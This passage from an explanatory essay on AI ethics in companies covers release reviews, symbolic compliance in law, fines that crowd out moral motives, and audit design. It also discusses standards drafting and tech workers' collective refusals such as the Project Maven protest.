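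Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Microsoft sells AI products and has its own responsible AI programme, so an account of growing professionalism serves its interests, although the finding about low priority is unflattering. The review also covers little about the newest systems, because most of the studies concerned older kinds of machine learning. The reviewers call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may differ. Only nine of the reviewed papers included participants from Asia.

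### When an ethics team reviews every release

Formal roles may improve a company's procedures without improving its products. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, treated these as separate outcomes. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics, or recently had, at eight US technology companies with between 300 and 300,000 employees. Some of the companies had much more established ethics programmes than others.

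Several teams had built lasting procedures. At one company, a staff member remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to attend an optional review, which later became compulsory with support from the company's leaders. In the more developed programmes, product teams had to submit test results and risk assessments before a release, and senior leaders sometimes spotted results that looked carefully selected. The ethics staff could also require certain changes before launch. Such a system removes a serious weakness of the informal work that Ali and colleagues described, in which checks depended on whether a product team was friendly.

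Staff found it much easier to get a problem measured than to get it fixed. One team got a fairness measure into the system its company used to compare versions of a product. Engineers could then see whether a change made the product less fair, but nobody had to act on the result. Fixing a problem might mean delaying a launch or removing a feature, which was usually the product team's decision.

Even well-developed procedures had limits. One applied scientist, at a company with clear guidelines and release reviews, was brought in three months before a major launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In another case, an ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive uses of a generative AI product. The product team considered one of these uses an exciting feature and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. The ethics team did change the product, and the outcome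 was probably fairly typical, since the team got what it wanted where the product team had least to lose.

Legal requirements were the most effective way to get a product team to act. One participant said that if a lawyer called something a legal requirement, it would override "any amount of executive disgruntlement". Ethics staff also got results when they could present a problem as poor product quality, or when a public scandal made executives nervous. Another participant saw "virtually no way" to get the work done when there was no legal risk and fairness strongly conflicted with the product's success.

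Relying on the law drew staff away from problems that no law covered. One participant had worked on helping users understand AI decisions until the team turned to compliance. The participant thought the new work served the company and its regulators, "and not … the people who are actually going to be using these products". "Minimum viable ethics" refers to this narrow range of concerns that staff can successfully pursue.

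Ahlawat and colleagues did not compare these companies with similar ones that had no ethics team, so the products might have been much worse without the staff. They also heard only the ethics staff's side. Product managers might have described some of the rejected proposals as impractical, or remembered changes that the ethics staff never heard about. The interviews do establish that a company can have a formal review and still leave the final decision with people who want to launch.

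### What a start-up was already doing

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's study of a small start-up shows in more detail which legal duties lead to new work. They followed the company for eight weeks after its workshop on the AI Act, and compared eight employees' views before and after the workshop. Most of the duties discussed did not legally bind the company because its products were not high-risk, but its leaders were preparing in case those duties applied later.

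The researchers sorted 14 requirements by how they related to the team's existing work. The product already met some of them. For example, the Act requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with AI, and an audit found that the product's labels and introductory messages did this, so the team only had to document it. Other requirements matched something the developers already wanted, such as the logging tool. The law may have brought that work forward, but the team would probably have done it anyway.

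The developers saw little connection between the quality of the product and three other requirements: technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance. They rated all three as high effort and low impact, and called the benefits of the documentation beyond compliance "negligible". The law is therefore likely to make the most difference to the work the team was least enthusiastic about, because nobody would have done it otherwise. After eight weeks, it was still unclear whether the documents would improve the product or only be symbolic compliance.

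However, employees' enthusiasm for a requirement is a poor guide to its value. Risk management may seem pointless to a developer whose product has not yet hurt anyone, and much of the documentation exists so that outsiders can check the company's claims. Finding out which duties were useful would require comparing products made with and without them.

One participant said after the workshop that governance seemed "less like a necessary evil". Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos had no control group of developers who were given the same duties without a workshop, and they warn that the change in attitude might not last. Participants may also have judged the exercise more favourably because a colleague had organised it and was studying the results.

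### The surgical checklist, where researchers counted deaths

In a rare case from medicine, researchers measured patient outcomes under a voluntary standard and then under an official requirement. The standard was the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, which has 19 items that a surgical team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some are basic, such as confirming the patient's identity and checking that any antibiotics have been given in time.

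Alex Haynes and colleagues published the first large test of the surgical checklist in 2009. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before their hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell by almost half. In 2010 Eefje de Vries and colleagues reported similar results for a longer checklist in the Netherlands.

From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. Hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time, but deaths and complications hardly changed.

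| Where | What researchers compared | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide (2009) | The same hospitals before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% of patients |
| Six Dutch hospitals (2010) | Before and after, alongside five hospitals without the checklist | 1.5% to 0.8% | 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients |
| 101 Ontario hospitals (2014) | The same hospitals before and after | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% of operations |

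The small fall in deaths in Ontario could have been chance. If it was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths across the province in three months, which would be well worth the few minutes a checklist takes. The plausible range ran from a reduction of about 20 per cent in the odds of death to a slight increase. That range is consistent with a useful benefit, but not with one close to the halving in the first trial.

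One possible explanation is that the first results overstated the checklist's benefit. The eight hospitals had no comparison group, so other improvements might have reduced deaths, and staff may have taken more care because researchers were watching. This cannot be the full explanation, though. In the Dutch study, results did not improve at the five hospitals without the checklist. A later trial in two Norwegian hospitals introduced the WHO checklist to five surgical specialities in random order, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance.

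Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because their risk of dying was already less than half that of patients in the first trial, which included hospitals in much poorer countries. Urbach and colleagues relied on routine hospital records, which can miss complications that trained observers would notice. Three months may also have been too short for teams to get used to the procedure.

The results may have differed because the hospitals adopted the checklist in different ways, and this is the explanation that matters most for other kinds of rules. The hospitals in the first trial had chosen to take part, and local teams trained the staff and adapted the checklist to their own operating rooms. Ontario, by contrast, required hospitals to report their use of the checklist. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is out of the room, and the hospital will still report full use. When the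 Ontario results were published, the patient safety expert Lucian Leape thought the most likely reason they were disappointing was that teams had not really used the checklist.

A voluntary checklist programme in South Carolina gives this idea some support. The death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, but rose slightly at the state's other hospitals. This suggests that a checklist can work outside a small trial when hospitals put effort into it. But hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme may be better managed than the rest, so they might have improved without it. None of these studies compared compulsory with voluntary adoption while holding other conditions equal, and Ontario's results do not prove that compulsion was the problem.

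### How far the comparison carries to software

The most transferable lesson is that counting the serious problems a review found, and how many the company fixed before release, would be more informative than counting reviews. If a regulator asks a software company only how many of its products went through an ethics review, the company can report 100 per cent, as Ontario's hospitals nearly did, without finding or fixing anything. Counts of problems need care too, because the number found depends on how hard the company looks.

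The medical results probably overstate how well rules would work in many ethical disputes over software. Everybody in an operating room wants the patient to survive, so a checklist helps the team do what it already intends. The faulty crane simulation was similar, because the company was glad to hear of a mistake. The case of the lender who wanted software to find people likely to take on unsustainable debt is much less similar. A checklist could remind the software team to consider the borrowers, but the lender would still want the product.

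Building software for hospitals does not necessarily give developers a surgeon's sense of duty either. Corrêa and colleagues describe interviews at three Finnish healthcare start-ups. The original researchers had chosen these companies because they expected them to pay more attention to ethics, but one response was "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule". The items on the surgical checklist are also based on a good understanding of what harms patients, whereas two experts might disagree about which measure of fairness a hiring program should meet.

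Harm from software is also harder to count. A hospital knows which patients died within a month of surgery, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that a program ranked her. For some products, though, the company has the data to measure harm. A firm that sells a ranking program could compare the program's scores for equally qualified applicants with and without a career break, before and after the firm adopts a standard.

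The Norwegian trial is a practical model for testing such standards. A company with 40 product teams could seldom introduce a serious release review to all of them at once, so it could randomize the order. For several months, some teams would work under the review while the others waited. Outside researchers could then test both groups' products for the same faults, without knowing which had been reviewed. They could also record how often a reviewer delayed a launch and whether an executive overruled the decision.

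## How ethics turns into compliance

A trial could show whether a release review works in its first few months, but it would show less about how the review works ten years later, when the people who fought for it have left and their successors know it mainly as a form to fill in. American employment law is old enough that researchers have been able to watch this kind of change happen.

### When a procedure becomes proof

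The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned American employers from discriminating by race or sex, but large inequalities at work persisted. The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent decades studying why. In *Working Law* (2016), she puts much of the blame on symbolic compliance, in which companies adopt the offices, documents and reviews that a rule calls for but behave much the same as before. The legal scholar Ari Waldman breaks her account into six steps in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020).

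1. Congress passes a vague law. The Act bans discrimination without defining it or saying how an employer should prevent it.
2. Lawyers and human resources staff explain the law to executives, mostly as a risk of being sued.
3. To reduce that risk, companies write anti-discrimination policies, appoint diversity officers and set up grievance procedures, which other companies copy.
4. These offices become the place where people apply the law from day to day. Someone who complains of discrimination talks to a company employee, who may treat the matter as a management problem.
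5. When an employee sues anyway, the company uses the procedure in its defence.
6. Judges begin by mentioning such procedures, later treat them as relevant, and finally accept their existence as evidence that the company did not discriminate.

The third step happened quickly. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman found that grievance procedures for non-union employees increased exponentially between 1964 and 1983. She also cites a small survey in which about a third of companies with 100 or more employees had one in 1984, up from 10 to 15 per cent in 1979. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of *Working Law*, Frank Dobbin notes that human resources and diversity experts exaggerated the legal danger to get executives to pay for such measures. Many of these experts may have sincerely wanted equality and found it easier to persuade executives by warning of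 lawsuits.

The best evidence for the last step comes from *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), which analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded whether each judge deferred to the employer's policies and procedures, meaning that the judge used them as evidence of fairness without seriously examining whether they worked. In the district courts, where cases start, deference occurred in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35 per cent by 1999. In the appeal courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s.

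In one case, an employee accused her supervisor of harassment. Her company's policy was that staff should report harassment to their immediate supervisor, in her case the man she was accusing, and the policy did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but still ruled for the company, saying that "any reasonable policy will do". A different court scrutinized how a power company applied its rule against employing relatives, after the company used the rule to refuse a woman a promotion. The judges found that the company had ignored the rule for many men whose wives worked there, and she won.

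Each procedure that a judge accepted without scrutiny was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. An employee who would otherwise have had an even chance would therefore have had a chance of about 25 per cent. If the judge had examined the procedure and found it adequate, the chance would have been about 23 per cent, so an unexamined procedure was almost as useful to the employer.

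Judges might have decided for the employer first and cited the procedure afterwards. Krieger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared opinions by the same judge, and when they looked at a type of ruling in which judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour. Neither check proves that deference caused the defeats. But either way, employers who read these opinions would learn that a weak procedure offers good protection in court. The sample also leaves out the many disputes that never led to a judge's opinion, including those that employees dropped because a procedure made their case look hopeless.

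Some procedures do change who gets promoted. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) tracked 708 private workplaces over three decades. Diversity training and diversity evaluations for managers did least to increase the share of women and black employees in management. The broadest gains came at companies that made a person or group responsible for progress, and training also worked better there. These findings partly answer a question Albiston (2019) asks in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, about when symbolic structures might be effective. They also fit the argument in *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) that managers' versions of the law are not always harmful.

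### Privacy by paperwork

Waldman thinks privacy law is going the same way. The GDPR, for example, requires "unambiguous" consent for ordinary data and "explicit" consent for sensitive data, but doesn't make clear how the two differ. Company lawyers and privacy officers have to decide, with their employer's interests in mind. The regulation defines risk as risk to the people whose data a company holds. But a deputy general counsel told Waldman that many of the programmes he had seen dealt with risks to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. A privacy impact assessment can then become a record that protects the company if something goes wrong.

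Some of the engineers Waldman interviewed described reviews that seemed to stop nothing. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Waldman told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove in an interview that technology companies are "really good at neutering process into check-box compliance".

Even an outside assessment can become a paperwork exercise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, often requires companies that have settled privacy cases to hire an independent assessor every two years. The first such assessment of Google, in 2012, relied on Google's own answers to the assessor's questions to conclude that the company had a process for identifying privacy risks. Waldman saw only a redacted version, so the hidden parts may have contained stronger evidence. But in another assessment, the accounting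 firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, a period in which Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

Waldman's evidence is thinner than Edelman's. He relies on interviews and documents, has no large sample of court decisions, and says that the process in privacy law is incomplete. Other researchers have drawn a more hopeful conclusion from the same vagueness. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed nine privacy officers regarded as leaders in their field. The officers said that because they could not be sure what the FTC would punish, they had to think about what customers expected instead of working through a list. These officers probably came from unusually good programmes. Waldman also found that some engineers had a much narrower idea of privacy than their company's privacy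 office did, so both accounts could be true of the same company.

Legislators have continued to rely on companies' internal procedures. According to Waldman's later article *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, most of the recent American privacy proposals combine individual rights over data with compliance duties inside companies.

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec singles out three of the conditions Edelman describes as especially important for symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law. Rules on AI in hiring meet all three. Their wording is often vague, experts disagree about how to measure fairness, and lawyers and consultants sell advice on both. American courts took decades to start treating procedures as proof of compliance, but the AI Act's presumption of conformity applies from the start. Authorities can overturn it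 only if they have the staff to investigate beyond the documents.

### When "is it legal?" replaces "is it right?"

A company can also follow a rule sincerely and still lose sight of its purpose. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit, which compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. Other laws ban discrimination on those grounds, but a software team that has just passed its audit may feel that it has dealt with bias without having checked how its tool treats older or disabled applicants.

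Some evidence from medicine suggests that people focus their effort on the items on a list. In 2004 the British government began paying family doctors extra for meeting targets in the care of certain long-term illnesses. Stephen Campbell and colleagues tracked 42 English practices and found that between 2005 and 2007 the quality of care for asthma and heart disease declined in the aspects that earned no payment. The doctors still had a general duty to provide good care, but the targets covered only part of it. Payments influence what people focus on more than most company checklists do, so the effect on a software team might be weaker.

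Christian Herzog and Sabrina Blank (2024) warn against outsourcing moral reflection in AI development and favour a more collaborative approach. An engineer who outsources reflection takes moral answers from a document or a specialist and treats them as technical requirements. Dividing the work is often sensible. A developer who uses an approved encryption method doesn't need to work out the ethics of data security from scratch. But specialists seldom see every detail of a product, and a developer who has stopped thinking about harm may not recognise a problem that a specialist should see.

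In a summary of *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, a paper he wrote with colleagues, Jan Gogoll (2022) argues that codes of ethics, which are supposed to keep people thinking, often stop them from doing so. He gives five reasons.

- The values in a code are too general to settle a particular case, especially when two of them conflict.
- Teams can pick whichever value supports what they already want to do.
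- Since a code can justify contradictory choices, readers may conclude that it makes no difference.
- Teams often consult the values afterwards, to describe a decision they have already made.
- Without clear guidance, developers fall back on gut feeling and choose the value that comes to mind first.

In the flood insurance dispute, for example, the client could have cited privacy and the engineer fairness, both from the same code.

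Gogoll and his co-authors recommend ethical deliberation instead, in which a team discusses the values at stake in its own product before, during and after development. This could help with questions that no checklist anticipated. But Gogoll also says that whether to build a product at all is usually a question for management. Even if Francine's colleagues had agreed with her about the client in a well-run discussion, the chief officer could still have told them to do their jobs. Deliberation can become a formality too, if managers schedule an hour for it after fixing the launch date. Gogoll admits that practical ways of getting engineers to consider values are rare.

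People's jobs can narrow their attention, as profit can. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) reports 14 interviews with people who design or oversee AI for fighting human trafficking. Most people in this field share a moral aim, but the interviewees' concerns still depended on their profession and employer. An investigator may look for evidence that will support a prosecution, while someone who supports survivors may think first about safety. Developers also make ethical choices that look technical, such as which features of an online advert should count as signs of trafficking. Some of those features also appear in adverts for consensual sex work, so a poor choice could draw police attention to people who have done nothing to deserve it. Some concerns reached the finished system, while others were narrowed or put off.

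It can be reasonable to ask only whether something is legal. People's moral views differ, and customers have not chosen a company's engineers to make moral decisions for them. A law at least sets the same rule for everyone, and voters can replace the legislators who write it. This argument is weakest where legislators have not yet considered a technology, or where the people it harms live abroad and have no vote. One of Orr and Davis's interviewees would refuse to break the law for a client but left everything else to the client, which can include many ethical questions in a new field.

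### When a fine becomes a price

Penalties might also weaken the motives they are meant to support. The best-known evidence is a 1998 experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay with them.

The researchers counted late parents for four weeks. Six of the ten centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70 at the time, for each child collected ten or more minutes late. Over the next few weeks, the number of late parents at these centres rose to about twice the original level. It stayed there until the study ended in week 20, even though the centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The four centres that never introduced a fine saw no such increase.

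One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Economists call this crowding out, because a payment or penalty displaces a moral motive. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation in which the parents' moral motives did not change. The parents' contract had not said what would happen if they were late, and some may have feared a serious response. The fine showed them that the worst consequence was small. This would also explain why removing the fine did not reduce lateness, since the parents had already learned how lenient the centre was.

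Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick (1999) asked people to play managers whose industry had agreed to limit pollution. Participants facing a weak penalty for breaking the agreement cooperated less than those facing none, and were more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. A stronger penalty brought cooperation back up. Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In Norway, some local authorities had to pay when they were slow to take patients out of hospital, and Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues (2010) found that patients stayed longer where these penalties applied.

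Other evidence suggests that this effect is not automatic. Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes (2012) reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives often weakened people's concern for others, but sometimes strengthened it. Ireland's 15-cent charge on plastic bags, introduced in 2002, cut their use by about 90 per cent. The charge was small, like the day-care fine, but it followed a public campaign about litter, so shoppers could see it as a reason to take litter more seriously.

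The findings on professionals are also mixed. Ruth McDonald and colleagues observed two English medical practices after the 2004 payments began and found no sign that the targets had damaged doctors' own motivation, although nurses were more worried. Doctors' long training and shared idea of good work may protect their motivation. As Mittelstadt argued, software developers have no comparable common aim.

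None of these studies involved software teams, and most fines for bad software would fall on the company, so crowding out is most likely among the managers who decide whether to pay for a test. In the invented market for ranking programs, skipping the test was worth €4 million a year. An expected fine of €1 million would not make testing worthwhile, and it might do more harm than no fine, because managers who had felt uneasy about an untested product could now budget for the fine and stop worrying. Fines are still worth keeping, since a large enough penalty works even on people who feel no guilt. But the evidence is a reason to avoid small, predictable fines and to explain publicly what harm a penalty is meant to prevent.

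### Who writes the standard

A standard may also be weak from the start because of who drafted it. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the technical standards for the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 committee members in January 2025. Of these, 55 per cent came from companies and consultancies, and fewer than one in ten from civil society.

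Money explains part of the imbalance. Drafting a standard takes years of meetings. A large company can pay an expert to attend as part of the job, while a charity that represents rejected job applicants would have to take someone off other work. The company also has more at stake in each clause, because a single word could determine whether it must redesign a product.

Critics object that these clauses involve political choices, such as how many wrongful rejections are acceptable or which groups a company must compare. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the Act was still a draft, that much of the real rule-making would happen in its standards, and that the standards bodies had little experience of fundamental rights.

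Defenders of the system can reply that engineers who build AI know which tests are feasible, and that a standard written without their help might be impossible to follow. The 55 per cent also includes small firms and consultants, who may disagree with the largest technology companies. National standards bodies nominate the experts and cast the formal votes, so companies cannot simply outvote everyone else. Consumer groups and trade unions that take part at European level can comment on drafts but cannot vote.

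To find out who won the arguments, researchers would need to compare successive drafts and trace which proposals survived, not just count members, but outsiders have had little access to the drafts. The European Ombudsman's request for more openness addresses this problem. Even finished standards usually cost money to read. In March 2024, in a case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest in access to them was strong enough to require their disclosure.

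In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the AI standards by letting a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and by allowing publication without a second formal vote if the first went well. They had good reason to hurry, because companies badly needed the standards. But each stage the committees skip gives poorly funded groups one fewer chance to object.

### What compliance does well

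Despite these criticisms, many people who work on AI would say compliance has value. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), Malone-Gawu interviewed nine practitioners who build or govern AI systems. Many saw regulation as a safeguard. Without it, they said, each team or company chose its own definition of fairness, and good intentions weakened as deadlines approached. Nine people cannot represent a whole industry, but even a dull compulsory check sets a minimum standard. It also applies to uninterested teams, which Ali and colleagues found could avoid voluntary checks.

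Compliance also brings funding for ethics work. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Waldman accepts that this threat gets executives to treat privacy as a priority and gives privacy staff influence at the highest levels. Presenting a law as a corporate risk narrows its purpose, but it also secures funding for the people who might defend that purpose. An ethics advocate who refused to mention legal risk, to keep the argument purely ethical, might lose that funding.

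Rules can keep having an effect after the people who introduced them have left, which few informal campaigns are likely to do. Conrad Miller (2017) studied American workplaces that had to follow affirmative action rules because their company held a federal contract. Five years after a workplace came under the rules, black employees' share of its workforce had risen by a modest average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing after the rules stopped applying, possibly because the company had already improved how it found and assessed applicants.

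These contractors faced more specific demands than most employers did under the Civil Rights Act. Dobbin contrasts the two systems, noting that in the 1970s the government set standards for contractors and enforced them. He gives the general law little credit for the progress women and minorities have made since 1964. In a 2018 review of *Working Law*, Carroll Seron judges the law somewhat less harshly, pointing out that far more women and minorities now hold responsible positions, as Edelman also acknowledges. It is hard to tell how much of that change would have happened anyway. But Miller's results suggest that bureaucratic rules can work when somebody checks the outcome.

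### Keeping a rule from decaying

Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators favour substantive accountability over procedural compliance. Several ways of doing this have been tried, mostly outside software.

The easiest way to keep ethics from turning into compliance is to make a team record its reasons. If a company accepts more wrongful rejections in exchange for a faster product, someone writes down the trade-off, who approved it and which alternatives they considered. Later employees can then challenge the reasoning. But a record can easily become the sort of after-the-fact justification that Gogoll describes. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability and found that people think more carefully when they know beforehand that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When people have to explain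 a decision they have already made, they tend to defend it.

This suggests setting the threshold before anyone sees the test results. American medical research has tried something similar. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large, publicly funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 out of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After researchers had to register in advance which outcome they would measure, only 2 out of 25 did. Treatments and trial methods also changed over the period, so registration may not account for the whole difference. But it did make it harder for researchers to search through their results for something favourable, which a software team under pressure to launch is also tempted to do.

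Some evidence also supports giving people the authority to stop a release. In Michigan, 103 intensive care units adopted a short checklist for inserting tubes into large veins, a procedure that can cause dangerous infections. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported that the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of tube use within 18 months. Unlike an ethics team that can only advise, the nurses did not have to persuade the doctor.

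The Michigan study had no comparison group, and the programme included training and regular feedback as well as the power to stop. When England tried a similar programme, infections fell sharply, but they were also falling in units that had not yet joined. The improvement may therefore have had other causes. Interrupting a doctor takes a few minutes, while holding back a software product can cost millions, so a company would be under much more pressure to overrule whoever stopped it. If overrides had to be written down and sent to the board, the board could at least see that pressure.

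The strongest evidence concerns outside audits, and much of it is about who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories. Some continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked.

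Auditors hired by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The arrangement also led plants to cut their pollution. A chemical reading is easier to check than a judgement about fairness, but auditors of software would have similar incentives.

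New York City's hiring law shows how an audit requirement can fail to produce audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found published bias audits for only 18. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

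Regulators have strengthened some weak audits. When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it also required future assessors to gather and test evidence independently rather than rely primarily on statements by Facebook's management. But where the AI Act requires an independent assessor, the company usually chooses and pays the assessor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

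## Workers who act together

Release reviews, audits and named managers rely on someone in authority being willing to use them, and that person often wants the product to launch. Workers can also make responsibility collective by refusing together to build a product. A company needs people to do the work, so if enough of them refuse, it stops, whether or not any rule forbids the product.

### Why the fourth refusal matters

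The figures in this example are invented. Ten engineers are available to build a surveillance product. The project needs seven of them, and management cannot hire replacements in time. Anyone who refuses to take part loses €20,000 in bonuses and promotion. Each of the ten would pay €50,000 to see the product stopped.

| Engineers who refuse | Engineers left | The project | Each refuser, compared with nobody refusing |
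|---|---|---|---|
| One | Nine | Goes ahead | €20,000 worse off |
| Three | Seven | Goes ahead | €20,000 worse off |
| Four | Six | Stops | €30,000 better off |

Up to three refusals make no difference to the product, but a fourth stops it. The six who kept working also get what they wanted, without giving anything up, so each worker would rather have four colleagues refuse instead.

If the engineers cannot discuss it, each has to guess what the others will do. An engineer's refusal changes the outcome only if exactly three of the other nine also refuse, and it is worth €20,000 only if the chance of that is above 40 per cent (20,000 ÷ 50,000). If each colleague refuses independently with the same probability, the chance of exactly three refusals is highest when that probability is one in three, and even then it is about 27 per cent (84 × (1/3)³ × (2/3)⁶). Ten engineers who all want the project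 stopped could therefore each reasonably decide to build it.

Real people also refuse because they don't want to take part, whatever effect refusing has. Miklian and Hoelscher found a 26 per cent chance of refusing or escalating among Silicon Valley developers. If each of the ten had that chance, four or more would refuse or escalate about a quarter of the time, but some of those who escalated would still end up doing the work.

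A prior agreement changes the choice because nobody has to be the first to refuse. Each engineer who signs promises to refuse once at least four have signed. If only three sign, nobody refuses and nobody loses anything, provided management doesn't see the list. If exactly four sign, anyone who backs out revives the project and gives up the €30,000 gain, so each has a selfish as well as a moral reason to keep the promise.

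If five people sign, one can quietly drop out and still get the result. A larger group is still safer, because management will respond. If it can borrow two engineers from another team, six people have to refuse. A larger group may also reduce the risk to each person, since a company can dismiss one specialist more easily than six. All of this depends on colleagues being able to talk privately and trust each other.

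### Project Maven

The best-known success came at Google in 2018. The company had signed a $9 million contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) recounts that about 4,000 employees signed a petition demanding that Google cancel the contract and state publicly that neither it nor its contractors would ever build technology for war.

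Nine influential engineers also refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between government data and everyone else's that Google needed to compete for secure contracts. Their power came from their standing in the company, which did not want to alienate or bypass them. Other engineers could probably have built the air gap without much trouble, so the nine lacked the blocking power of the four in the example.

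In June 2018 Google responded to the protest by announcing that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. This was less than the petition had asked for, because Google served out the contract and said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

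The principles did affect at least one later decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications.

Google removed the pledge on weapons in February 2025, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. In spring 2026 the company agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter of protest when news of the likely deal leaked. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that they included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. The employees argued that Google would have no way to monitor what the military did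 with its models on those networks. The letter later gathered about 1,000 signatures.

Google kept the deal and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. The agreement says the technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that it does not oblige the Pentagon to respect those limits.

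The second protest may have failed for several reasons. It was much smaller than the first. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 by late 2025, so the share who signed fell from nearly 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. A former engineer who had resigned over Maven blamed layoffs, which make people afraid for their jobs, and said that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Some staff had not heard of the letter. Google could also point out that rivals had accepted the same terms, whereas the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing them. The earlier contract was also easier to give up because it was worth only $9 million.

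### Campaigns since 2024

Employees at other large AI companies have also organised since 2024, with mixed results.

| Company | What workers did | Signatures, dismissals or departures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | Sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government | About 50 dismissals, by the organisers' count | Google kept the contract |
| Microsoft, 2024–25 | Protests against the Israeli military's use of its cloud | Several dismissals, including four in August 2025 | Microsoft cut off some services to one military unit |
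| OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2024 | Open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks | 13 current and former employees | No joint commitment from the companies |
| Amazon, 2025 | Open letter against the company's rapid expansion of AI | More than 1,000 signatures | No public concession at the time |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Internal dissent over its own Pentagon deal | At least one senior resignation | The chief executive apologised and promised to renegotiate parts of it |

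Microsoft's concession in September 2025 is the clearest of these. Employees had protested for over a year, once by interrupting the chief executive's speech and once by occupying the president's office. But the company acted after the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and it credited the newspaper rather than the protesters. OpenAI's staff also had help from customers who boycotted ChatGPT.

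Outside pressure played a similar part in an earlier campaign at Amazon. In 2018, 500 employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police. Amazon did not suspend the sales until June 2020, during mass protests over the murder of George Floyd. Boag and colleagues think years of work by researchers, activists and employees had given the company a response it could adopt quickly when the protests put it under pressure.

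The letter about a right to warn had few signers, and they asked for a procedure rather than the end of a contract. One of their requests was an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and independent experts. California's SB 53 later required an internal channel of this kind, but many people had lobbied for that law, so the letter was at most part of the reason for it.

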